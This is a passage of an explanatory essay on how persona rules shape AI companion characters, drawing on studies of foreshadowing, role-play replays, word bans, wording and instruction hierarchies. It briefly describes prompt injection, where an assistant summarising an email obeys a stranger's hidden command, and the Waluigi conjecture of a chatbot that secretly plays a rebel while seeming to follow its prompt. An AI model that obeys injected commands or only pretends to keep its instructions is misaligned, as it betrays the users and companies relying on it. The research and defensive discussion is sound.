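So far, the rule has counted as evidence for a steady romance, but a novelist might use it to foreshadow a betrayal. If a woman declares on the first page of a novel that she would never betray her husband, many readers will expect her to do it by the last. If models have learned this pattern, the user's rule could make the companion more likely to break it.

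Cleo Nardo made a general argument of this kind in a 2023 blog post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. Nardo argues that rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum that forbids discussion of pink elephants has probably had such discussions. Nardo imagines a chatbot whose prompt describes it as hating croissants. The prompt fits a character who sincerely hates them, but also a rebel who is pretending. A single line praising croissants would rule out the sincere character, but nothing the chatbot says can rule out the rebel, who may still be pretending. Nardo therefore conjectures that the chatbot will eventually become the rebel if the conversation goes on long enough. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models the effect formally, but it is also theoretical and does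 not test promises of fidelity.

In the invented example, the rule cut the weight of the betrayal story from 0.30 to 0.05. This requires the rule's wording to be about eight times as common in steady romances as in betrayal stories. If the wording were instead twice as common in betrayal stories as in steady romances, the betrayal story's weight would rise to 0.46 and the chance of a confession to 2.4%, and the user would do better to leave the rule out. No one has measured which ratio is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between a line in a character description and a vow that Mara speaks herself.

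Nardo's claim about long conversations is less convincing, because each faithful reply makes a betrayal story less likely, even though no single reply rules it out. If a character in a betrayal story has a 5% chance of confessing in each reply, fifty replies without a confession reduce the weight of that story from 0.05 to less than 0.005. Faithful replies would not count against a character who pretended forever, but that character would never break the rule.

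The closest experiment also points against the foreshadowing idea. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories. Each pair shares a sentence that fits one story and contradicts an earlier detail in the other. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, but only one version has described her as a vegetarian. The researchers measured the sentence's *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns the words a lower probability. All six models gave the sentence a lower probability, on average, when it contradicted the story. For stories about character traits, average perplexity in Llama-3.1-70B rose from 6.3 to 11.7, so each token was roughly half as probable.

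If an established trait strongly suggested its own violation, the results should have been the opposite. But the experiment had no version without the trait, and a user deciding whether to write a rule needs that comparison. A trait such as being a vegetarian is also not quite a vow, and the stories were written for psychology experiments, not as romances.

De Langis and colleagues also report that the models' perplexity rose less when a character acted against a trait than when an event did not suit the setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant. This might mean that a character's traits affect the models' predictions less than general knowledge does. But the proportional difference is small for some models. In Llama-3.1-70B, perplexity roughly doubled in both cases.

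Models often handle foreshadowing poorly, which also limits how much it can explain about what a character does next. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut off book summaries just before an earlier set-up paid off and had six models write the next part. Another model scored each continuation 1 if it delivered the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. With ordinary prompts, the averages ran from 0.48 to 0.66, and many continuations ignored the set-up. The researchers' method, which told the model what payoff was due, raised the averages to between 0.78 and 0.94.

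These payoffs were often harder to predict than an affair. One example is *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, in which someone steals a boot so that a dog can learn the scent of the boot's owner. A model that cannot infer why the boot was stolen might still predict the affair that tends to follow "I would never cheat on you" in stories.

The idea that a promise of fidelity makes an affair more likely is still an untested conjecture. Researchers could test it by running the story many times with and without the promise in the persona text, and ideally also with an unrelated sentence of the same length in its place. If the conjecture is right, the runs with the promise should produce the most affairs. Researchers could also move the promise into Mara's own dialogue, where it would look more like the opening of a novel.

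## Whether the model's own habits favour drama or caution

Removing the persona text shows what a model has a character do by default. In the largest experiment of this kind, when the model's default differed from the character, the default was more often the cautious one. We might expect the opposite if a model has learned from many stories about affairs and feuds, since those could lead it to pull any character towards drama, whatever the persona text says.

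### Forty stories, replayed

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 20 English short stories from magazines and 20 unpublished Chinese scripts for short dramas, 12 of them urban romances. They stopped each story between 50% and 70% of the way through. A language model used the text up to that point to write a persona for each main character, covering traits, relationships, secrets and aims. Another model then played all the main characters. The researchers compared the result with the author's ending, after checking that the story was new to all the models.

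Six models replayed every story, making 240 replays in total: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. No part of the program steered the plot. A separate model decided who acted next and what each action led to. A replay ended when the characters had settled the central conflict, when nothing new was happening, or when they ran out of rounds.

A judge model then listed 3,846 decision points, moments when a character made a choice with consequences. The researchers reran each one after replacing the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story." The character kept its name, its location, its memories of events and the history of the replay so far. Its choice in this rerun is the model's default.

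The judge gave every action one of five labels, based on how hard the character pushed. From weakest to strongest, the labels were *yield* (give way), *hold* (wait or carry on as before), *press* (pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking), *oppose* (openly refuse or accuse) and *cross* (use force, threats, theft or deception). The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and chose the label that the persona called for. The judge could also allow a neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it.

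In one story, two restorers named Caspar and Nell are trying to leave the manor of Lady Isolde, who orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona puts loyalty to a companion above his own comfort, so the judge expected him to oppose her. In the replay, he refused to leave Nell. In the second run, without the persona, he walked towards his room and looked for exits on the way. The persona therefore seems to have changed his choice. If he had refused both times, he would still have acted in character, but there would be no evidence that he needed the persona to do so.

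### The persona's call and the model's willingness

The researchers describe each choice as the product of two factors:

P(action | persona, story so far) ∝ call × willingness

The call is how strongly the persona favours an action in that situation. Willingness is how readily the model produces the action regardless of the persona. ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get each action's probability we multiply its call by its willingness and divide by the sum of these products over all the actions.

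Suppose Mara's persona text gives a call of 0.9 for staying faithful and 0.1 for straying, and the model tends towards drama, with a willingness of 0.2 for staying and 0.8 for straying. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so Mara stays faithful with a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. With a cautious model, whose willingness is 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for straying, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, and she stays faithful 99% of the time. The chance of an affair falls from 31% to about 1% with the same persona text.

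A user who is stuck with the dramatic model could try writing a stronger rule. To reach 99%, the call for staying would have to be about 400 times as strong as the call for straying, instead of nine times, which may be more than any wording can achieve.

If the model is equally willing to write either action, the persona alone determines what the character does, and if the persona doesn't cover the matter, the model's willingness determines it. If the model has zero willingness to write an action, the character never takes that action, however strongly the persona supports it. That would suit Mara's user but frustrate a user whose character is meant to be a murderer.

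The formula assumes that willingness stays the same whatever the persona says. This may be too simple, because a rule can also change which type of story the text seems to belong to, as in the earlier formula. The researchers used their formula to interpret the results and did not estimate willingness numerically.

### How often the persona made a difference

Before counting, the researchers checked that the characters still reflected their personas. At five points in each replay, they asked every character nine questions, such as what it would never do. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and they usually did not fall as the story went on. The researchers left out characters that did badly, which reduced the number of decision points from 3,846 to 2,824.

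The default already fitted the persona at about three quarters of these points, ranging from 72% with Kimi to 81% with Gemini. The characters acted within their personas' range 80 to 86% of the time, so much of what looks like obedience might have happened anyway. Where the default did not fit, the character followed the persona 54 to 68% of the time with five of the models, but only 36% with Gemini.

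These figures probably understate the persona's effect, because the second run removes the persona for only one step, after it has already shaped the story. If Caspar has spent twelve rounds protecting Nell, the model may have him protect her again without any persona. Zhang and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, the true share of choices the persona changed lies between the share it visibly changed and the share where the character acted within its range. For GPT-5.5, that puts the true share between 17% and 86%.

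One assumption is that when a persona changes an action, the new action is always one the persona supports. The other is that if the persona made no difference, the second run would produce the same label as the first. But the model chooses words partly at random, so two runs with the same persona could also differ. The researchers expect the labels to be broad enough that this randomness won't change them, but that is hard to check because they ran each replay only once.

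The judge's labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 300 decision points, its labels for what the persona called for agreed moderately with the researchers' labels (kappa = 0.54), though the researchers agreed with one another no better.

### Where the default was too weak or too strong

At one decision point in six, the default was weaker than the persona called for. At one in ten, it was stronger. The results differ by the kind of action, as this table for all six models shows:

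| What the persona called for | Default did it | Character did it | Character did something weaker | Share of decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 52.9% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 18.3% |
| Cross | 66% | 80% | 20% | 17.5% |

The caution is clearest in the last row. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder a fifth of the time, and about a third of the time with GPT-5.5. Lady Isolde's persona, for example, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she affirmed this in every interview and got full marks for her traits. But at a point where the persona called for force, she backed off, just as she did without the persona.

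Across the six models, characters with higher trait scores were no more likely to make choices that depended on their persona. So if a user asks Mara whether she is faithful and she firmly says yes, the user has learned little about what she will do when Daniel turns up.

The second row is less reassuring for someone who wants a character to refrain from something. When the persona called for "hold", the character did so only 69% of the time, and most of the misses were stronger actions. Some of the misses may not be real, because the judge could allow a neighbouring label, but this can explain only part of the gap. The characters missed about 60 of the roughly 190 decision points that called for "hold", while the allowance excused at most about 30 of all 2,824 actions. Even if all of those were "hold" cases, about half of the misses would remain.

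The persona also made little difference in that row, raising the share of matching actions from 66% to 69% for "hold", compared with 70% to 85% for "oppose". With only about 190 cases, the small gain for "hold" could easily be due to chance, as could part of the gap between "hold" and "oppose". A rule about fidelity requires a character to refrain from doing something, so it would be worth testing whether personas are generally better at making characters act than at making them refrain.

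Still, a stronger action is not necessarily a dramatic one. A character who asks a question when they should have waited has moved from "hold" to "press". The scale also does not measure betrayal. A secret affair would count as "cross" because it involves deception, but confessing to it might count only as "press", which includes telling someone the truth.

### Stories that do not get anywhere

The judge also rated mood, plot intensity, progress towards settling the central conflict, and warmth between the characters at five points in each replay and original. On average, all six models scored below the originals on all four measures. Of the 40 originals, 39 settled their central conflict. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 118 came to a standstill and 102 were still going when they ran out of rounds. In one script, a secretary can save her cousin by accepting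 a deal. In the original, she accepts, and the story continues to an engagement two years later. In all six models' replays, she was still undecided at the end.

This counts against the idea that models pull every character towards drama. A model with that habit should have had the secretary accept, refuse or run off with someone else. The researchers also replayed all 40 stories using GPT-5.5 with no personas from the start. The plots were even less intense and progressed less, so the personas had been moving the stories along.

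The stories were cooler partly because relationships stayed strained. This was clearest in the Chinese scripts, whose original endings were warm and happy. By the last rating, the replays of these scripts were more intense than the originals, because the original writers had resolved the conflict and the models had not. Mood barely changed during the replays, so the characters stayed in their quarrel without growing more miserable. A companion with this habit might never make up after an argument, though it might also never have an affair.

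The experiment may also exaggerate the models' caution. Every character's instructions said that waiting and de-escalating were acceptable and included the line "Never add drama for its own sake." All the replays used this text, so we cannot tell what the models would have done without it. SillyTavern's default opening, by contrast, only asks for the next reply in a fictional chat. The model that decided the consequences of each action may also have had cautious habits, and the researchers did not try replacing it.

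### Before and after post-training

These results seem to conflict with the idea that models take up the plots in their training data. Post-training, which all six models had gone through, may partly explain this. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 32B from before and after each stage of post-training. They gave each version the openings of stories and had it write the rest. The openings came from 3,023 stories in *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

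A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, then labelled each sentence by its main emotion. These are the approximate results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Main emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final model wrote less than half as much. Post-training also made the stories move from topic to topic in more even steps. But sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage, so the final model could still write tender or sad scenes.

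The 47% figure may be too high. The base model's sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain some conflict. The researchers also gave the base model only the story, but told the later versions to continue it in the same style and finish it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the first stage of post-training from that of the instructions.

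The direction of the change is more certain, because Li and colleagues also found it in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When these models continued *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of sentences classed as conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 55–68% before post-training to 33–39% after it. The figure for human authors was about 41%, so these models ended up only slightly calmer than people, while OLMo ended up far calmer.

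### Gentle stories are conventional too

A post-trained model tends to write gentle stories when the prompt doesn't specify a plot. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 50 stories from each of 236 countries, specifying only the nationality. In most of the stories they read, someone in a small town or village, often just back from the city, solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a community event. There was almost no romance.

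Such plots are as conventional as a love triangle. Rettberg and Wigers compare them to Hallmark television films, in which a woman often returns to her home town, except that those films include a romance. So a model can avoid drama and still follow a genre convention. If a user wrote that Mara is a ruthless banker, the model could have her organise a harvest festival, which would also contradict the persona text.

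Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found even more repetition. They collected 20,000 stories from small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in about half, the name "Elias" in more than a quarter, and "Mara" in 16.7%.

The researchers looked for the source of these words in OLMo's training data, which is public. The words were rare in pretraining, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of them. They were more common in the later stages, where models learn from preferred answers and from rewards, but still appeared in only about a tenth of the stories. Much of the fiction in post-training was fan fiction or had adult themes, which OLMo does not typically write when asked for a story.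 Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training may teach models to prefer the safest examples, but they did not test this.

This result suggests that even if a companion's training data contain a huge number of affairs, the model will not necessarily write affairs at the same rate. A small amount of later training may affect what it writes more than the many novels in that data.

All these stories began with very short prompts. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed ones. A model worked out a prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 published stories, and five models then wrote stories from those prompts. The main character was morally ambivalent in 38% of the models' stories, compared with 59% of the human-written ones. The models also wrote fewer subplots and more often resolved the story through a character's inner understanding or acceptance.

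Two smaller findings support the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that characters in models' science fiction got on better with one another than those in human stories. According to *Spoiler Alert* (2026), models' stories become predictable well before they end, while *New Yorker* stories keep up their tension. A popular test of creative writing nevertheless gave the models higher scores than the *New Yorker* authors. A developer who relied on that test would have little reason to correct the habit.

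StoryScope found tidy endings, whereas most of the ANIMASK replays by Zhang and colleagues had no proper ending. The task may explain the difference. In StoryScope the model was the author and could arrange an ending, while in ANIMASK it spoke for one character at a time and nobody was responsible for the plot. A companion app is closer to ANIMASK, except that one of the characters is a real person who can move the story forward.

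### Differences between models

Models differ in how much drama they write. In StoryScope, events escalated least in Claude's stories. GPT used gossip and rumour to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44 to 55% for the other sources. Gemini's stories tended to have bleak settings. Russell and colleagues did not count affairs, but a model that often uses rumours might be more likely to have someone tell Mara's partner about Daniel.

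Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, measured how stable such preferences are. They gave six models a list of 200 story features and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for planning a story. They repeated this 160 times with each of three instructions, which described the model as an ordinary writer, one focused on quality or one focused on creativity. Under the ordinary instruction, two lists from GPT-5 shared nine or ten features on average. Two lists from Alibaba's Qwen shared about three, barely more than the two that random choices would share.

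Switching models usually changed the lists more than switching instructions did. This suggests that changing a companion's model could alter a character's habits more than rewording the persona text would. The evidence is limited, because choosing features from a list differs from writing a scene, and the three instructions were very general and forbade nothing.

### What this means for companions

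The habits depend on the kind of model. Base models tend to write more conflict than people do, while models trained as general assistants tend to write less. Assistants also keep characters from extreme acts, although they sometimes have a character act when it should have waited. If Mara runs on such an assistant, we would not expect it to introduce an affair unprompted by default. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that Replika used around 2020 lacked the post-training of later assistants, so their habits may have been closer to a base model's.

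None of these studies tested a companion app. The apps may use models trained further for role-play, which could bring back some of the drama that assistant training removed. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who used companion apps, described characters that picked fights and accused them of cheating, which does not sound overly cautious.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test designed for companions, shows how much a model's response can depend on the conversation. Infidelity is one of the harms it covers. In one example, GPT-4o mini plays Morgan, who is in an exclusive relationship. Morgan's partner says that Morgan's voice changes whenever someone called Riley comes up, and demands a yes or no answer about whether Morgan has romantic feelings for Riley. Morgan admits to the attraction and suggests that there is no need to choose between Riley and the partner.

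This is the same model that wrote thousands of stories for Rettberg and Wigers with almost no romance in them. Despite that gentle default, Morgan made an admission once the partner had set up a jealous scene and asked a leading question. A single example cannot show how often this happens, or whether Morgan would have answered differently if the prompt had said nothing about an exclusive relationship.

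## Why forbidding something can make it more likely

Morgan's partner brought up romantic feelings for Riley before Morgan did. A user's rule can also introduce a subject. If the persona text contains "Mara never cheats", the app sends the word "cheats" to the model with every message, near Mara's name. To follow the rule, the model has to combine "cheats" with "never". If "never" has too little effect, the sentence mainly connects Mara with cheating.

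Some companion apps warn users about this. In 2024, for example, Digi advised new users that saying they dislike pizza would encourage the character to talk about pizza. The supposed cause here is the mere mention of the word, whereas in the foreshadowing conjecture, a promise of fidelity hints at how the story will end. Researchers have tested the effect of mentioning a word, at least for single words.

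### Forbidding one word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) wrote 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", that each had an obvious one-word answer. A small post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered two versions of each prompt. One asked only for a one-word answer, and the other also told the model not to use the expected word, here "Paris".

Rana first measured how strongly each prompt favoured the word when nothing forbade it. This *semantic pressure*, P₀, is the probability that the model answers with that word, added up across spellings such as "Paris" and "PARIS" but excluding longer words such as "Parisian". P₁ is the same probability with the ban in place, so P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowered it. A negative difference means the ban made the word more likely.

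The model then answered each prompt with a ban 16 times, which gave 40,000 answers:

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

Rana fitted a curve to these answers:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

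The curve gives a failure rate of about 5% when P₀ is 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. It predicts the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

The ban in the last row was more effective than it looks from the 44% figure, because without it the model would have used those words at least 80% of the time. Judging by Rana's averages, the ban lowered the probability of those words by about 56 percentage points. In the first row, the same averages show almost no change, and if anything a rise of about one point. So the ban helped a lot with words the model was likely to use but, on average, didn't help with words it was unlikely to use.

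If rules about plots work similarly, the rule "Mara never cheats" would have little effect in a calm conversation with a model that rarely writes affairs. It would have more effect in a jealous scene, but would also fail more often there.

### How the ban fails inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers. Each layer combines attention with a feed-forward part, which processes the information at the current position. Rana estimated the probability the forbidden word would have if processing stopped after each layer. This probability stayed near zero for the first 22 layers and rose only in the last six.

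Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contained the banned word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Among the prompts with the highest pressure, the word's average probability without the ban was 0.94 for failures and 0.93 for successes. With the ban, it fell only to 0.86 for failures, but to 0.22 for successes.

In the last layer, attention lowered the word's *logit*, the score the model converts into a probability, while the feed-forward part raised it. In high-pressure successes, attention contributed −1.2 and the feed-forward part +9.7. In failures, attention lowered the score less (−0.8) and the feed-forward part raised it more (+12.4).

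To test whether these layers cause the outcome, Rana replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from the run without the ban. This had no effect in the early layers. In the last layer, it raised the word's probability by 0.38 in successes, because it removed the effect of the ban. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15 in the late layers, so the ban had been making the word more likely there.

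The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention cannot explain why it fails in some cases and succeeds in others. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and contained other errors, and Rana has since rerun all the experiments.

The failures differ in what the ban did to the word's probability:

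- In 27.2% of them, the ban raised it. This also happened in 12.8% of successes.
- In 39.9%, the ban lowered it by more than 0.1, but not by enough.
- In the remaining 32.9%, the ban lowered it by 0.1 or less.

Across all 2,500 prompts, including those where the ban worked, the ban raised the word's probability in about 410, or one in six. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead, such as "any cities", but did not test this. It might help where naming the word makes it more likely, but not where the ban is too weak.

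These results come from one small model that gave one-word answers. Mara's replies are much longer, and she could confess to an affair without using any particular word.

### The white bear

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more, an effect called *ironic rebound*. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for a similar effect. In 5,000 prompts, they named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured how probable the forbidden word was after that text.

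The rebound was strongest when the added text was about the same topic, weaker when it was grammatical filler, and weakest when it repeated the surrounding text. A romantic scene is closely related to fidelity, so it might weaken Mara's rule more than a chat about the weather would. The repetition result is less useful to her user, because the repeated text was the surrounding text and not the rule itself.

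The evidence that the ban caused the rebound is weak. The main measure compares the banned word's probability with its probability after the longest added texts, but any recent mention of a word may make it more likely, with or without "do not". Mann and colleagues also traced the effect mainly to attention in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the decisive changes in the last few layers. Most of the nine models Mann and colleagues tested were old or very small. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, showed little or no rebound.

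### Bans that work on the words they name

In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words printed on a card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models play 194 cards in Italian. Google's small Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list them, and in 91.2% when it did. This suggests that naming a forbidden word doesn't usually make a model more likely to use it.

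GPT-OSS-20B followed the rules 97.4% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it did not. When the researchers blocked the forbidden words as Gemma wrote, its figure rose to 98.5%. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the answer itself, which the program did not block. A companion app could block the word "affair" in the same way, but Mara could still say that she has been spending her nights with Daniel.

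A ban in the persona text of a real companion had a similarly narrow effect. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion named Lita for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to talk like a child of about primary-school age, and the persona text banned poetic language, naming particular expressions. Those expressions almost never appeared in its messages. But Lita used other sensory words, which the text did not name, about twice as often as the users did. The study used only one version of the persona, so it cannot show how Lita would have talked without the ban.

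### From words to plots

Writers who want to avoid a cliché often don't know what form it will take, so they may give the model a general instruction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this approach on names that models overuse, such as Elara and Elias. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and compared several ways of getting more varied names.

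Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. The most common name's average share of characters rose from 20.9% to 22.8%. The researchers' main measure, the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name, rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small enough to be due to chance. Models also repeat the opening words of sentences, and the instruction left this repetition largely unchanged or made it worse. In one case, it rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

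Forbidding a list of each model's 20 most common names worked better. It nearly eliminated repetition of those names and cut the overall chance of a match from 7.3% to about 1.6%. But the models began to repeat other names. Gemma replaced Tiber with Hemlock, and the share of characters with real given names in English stories fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath in about 200 stories.

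The most effective method left the choice of names only partly to the model. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then suggested five sets of names to fill them. A program kept count of the names and rejected sets containing any that were already too common. This reduced the chance of a match by 95%, to 0.4%, but used about 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. Without the filter, filling the blanks from several suggestions still reduced the chance by 89%.

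If the same thing happens with plots as with names, a user who forbids an affair may get a secret child or a former husband instead. The remedy for names is harder to apply to plots, because a program can easily count names, but detecting a betrayal requires interpreting the scene.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) had groups of models take turns writing whole stories from the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories and had to make its own as different as possible. The stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled stories by people, even in a group that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Thennal and Hatzel compared the stories using a program that agreed with human judges 77% of the time.

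The instruction asked for difference in general and did not forbid a particular plot. No known study has tested a rule such as "no love triangles" in this way. The studies of words and names give some reason to expect that such a rule would reduce love triangles, but less reason to expect that it would make the whole story calmer.

### Does positive wording work better?

The most careful comparison of wordings on recent models is by Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models 100 short questions and required an answer of an exact length, expressed in different ways. These are the results for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with eight words as the example:

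| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |

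Plain negative wording lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and the worst "avoid" sentence lowered it by twice as much. But two negative sentences did about as well as the positive one. Positive wording could also do badly. In a separate test with nine models, the original positive sentence succeeded 54.9% of the time, a longer one 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end 36.7%.

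In the length tests, every wording with the phrase "exactly eight words" scored at least 46.9%, and no other wording scored above 40.8%. Zhan and colleagues did not test this pattern separately, but it suggests that stating the desired result may matter more than leaving out "not".

Another task required the answer to contain a given word exactly once. Six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with positive wording, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". Most of the failures with "avoid" were answers that left the word out. The models may have treated the word as forbidden, which is the opposite of a rebound. The wording made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 on this task, while GPT-4o mini did much worse with negative wording. On a task that required data in a strict format, "avoid" worked best, although no wording succeeded more than 21% of the time.

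Studies of programming also give mixed results. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched how they usually write code, and 9.3 points less often when the rules went against it. Positive rules seemed easier to follow, but the study did not test this directly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that every rule that on its own improved a coding agent's results was negative, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every rule that harmed them was positive, such as "follow code style". But they measured whether the agent solved the task, not whether it obeyed the rule, so an agent could have followed a positive rule perfectly and done worse because of it.

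### Rewriting Mara's rule

Replika tells users that its system processes positive statements more effectively than negative ones, but it cites no test of this. It recommends "Catrina is friendly" over "Catrina is not unfriendly". The second version is a double negative, and the double negative that Zhan and colleagues tried, "Do not fail to", did as well as the positive sentence.

Suppose Mara's user is called Sam. Following Replika's advice, he might replace "Mara never cheats" with this:

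> Sam is Mara's only partner. Mara spends her evenings at home with Sam. When someone flirts with Mara, she says she is with Sam and leaves. When something troubles Mara, she tells Sam the same day.

The first sentence has the best support. It keeps most of the original meaning without mentioning cheating, because "only" excludes other partners. Zhan and colleagues compared sentences with the same meaning in their experiments, so their results apply more directly to this sentence than to the others, which replace the rule with facts about Mara's life.

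Those facts may make the chat look more like a steady romance, but they rule out much less than the prohibition does. Mara can spend every evening with Sam and still see Daniel at lunchtime. The last sentence could even backfire, because a woman who tells her partner everything might confess to an affair.

The third sentence tells Mara what to do instead of what to avoid. In the ANIMASK replays, the persona changed characters' behaviour more when it called for open refusal than when it called for waiting, though the difference could partly be due to chance. The third sentence also puts flirting into the input, so it does not entirely avoid the problem of naming what the user fears.

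Sam could also keep the prohibition and add the positive sentences. The results from Taboo and Lita suggest that a ban usually reduces what it names, while Rana's suggest that it may have no effect or do slight harm when the model was already unlikely to write what the ban names. No known study has compared these versions in a companion app.

Researchers could compare the prohibition with the rewrite by running each repeatedly, as they would to test the foreshadowing conjecture, while keeping the position and length of the text the same. If Mara confesses in 6% of replies under the prohibition and 3% under the rewrite, they would need about 750 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

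## Which instructions a model treats as binding

However Sam words the rule about Mara, the model receives it in a prompt that also contains the company's instructions, stored memories and his later messages. Developers have tried to train models to give some of this text more weight than the rest. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the sources of instructions to determine which one prevails when two conflict. If the rule ranks above Sam's question about Daniel, we might expect Mara to stay faithful whatever Sam asks.

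### From computer security to companions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the ranking as a defence against attacks. They compared a language model to a computer's operating system, which gives some programs full control and restricts others. In their view, models treated every instruction as if it had full control. An assistant asked to summarise an email might therefore carry out a command that a stranger had hidden in it.

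Their remedy was to train a model to obey the more trusted source. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they used three levels of trust and created examples of conflicts between those levels. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the examples, first with example answers and then with rewards based on human preferences. They wanted to protect companies and users from attackers and weren't trying to keep clichés out of users' stories.

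OpenAI now uses a longer ranking, which it sets out in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. It adopted the present order in September 2025, and the later changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), up to August 2026, do not mention the levels. From highest to lowest, they are:

| Level | What belongs to it | Example for a companion app |
|---|---|---|
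| Root | Rules that nobody can override | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | Rules that only OpenAI can set | Special rules for younger users |
| Developer | Instructions from the company that runs the app | "Write Mara's next reply" |
| User | Messages from the person using the app | Sam's side of the chat |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | No swearing, unless the character is a pirate |
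| No authority | The model's own replies, output from tools, quoted text | Mara's earlier lines |

To apply the ranking, the model should collect every instruction that might be relevant to its reply. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or purpose of a higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. A later message can replace an earlier one by contradicting it or by changing the context so that the earlier one no longer matters. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should assume, where plausible, that the earlier context still applies.

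Higher-level instructions are designed to override persona text when the two conflict. Since October 2025, a root-level section of OpenAI's rules has discouraged replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Suppose Sam writes, "Mara never encourages me to see my friends." If Mara encourages him anyway, the model has overridden a clear rule because OpenAI ranks the root-level section above it, not because of a genre convention.

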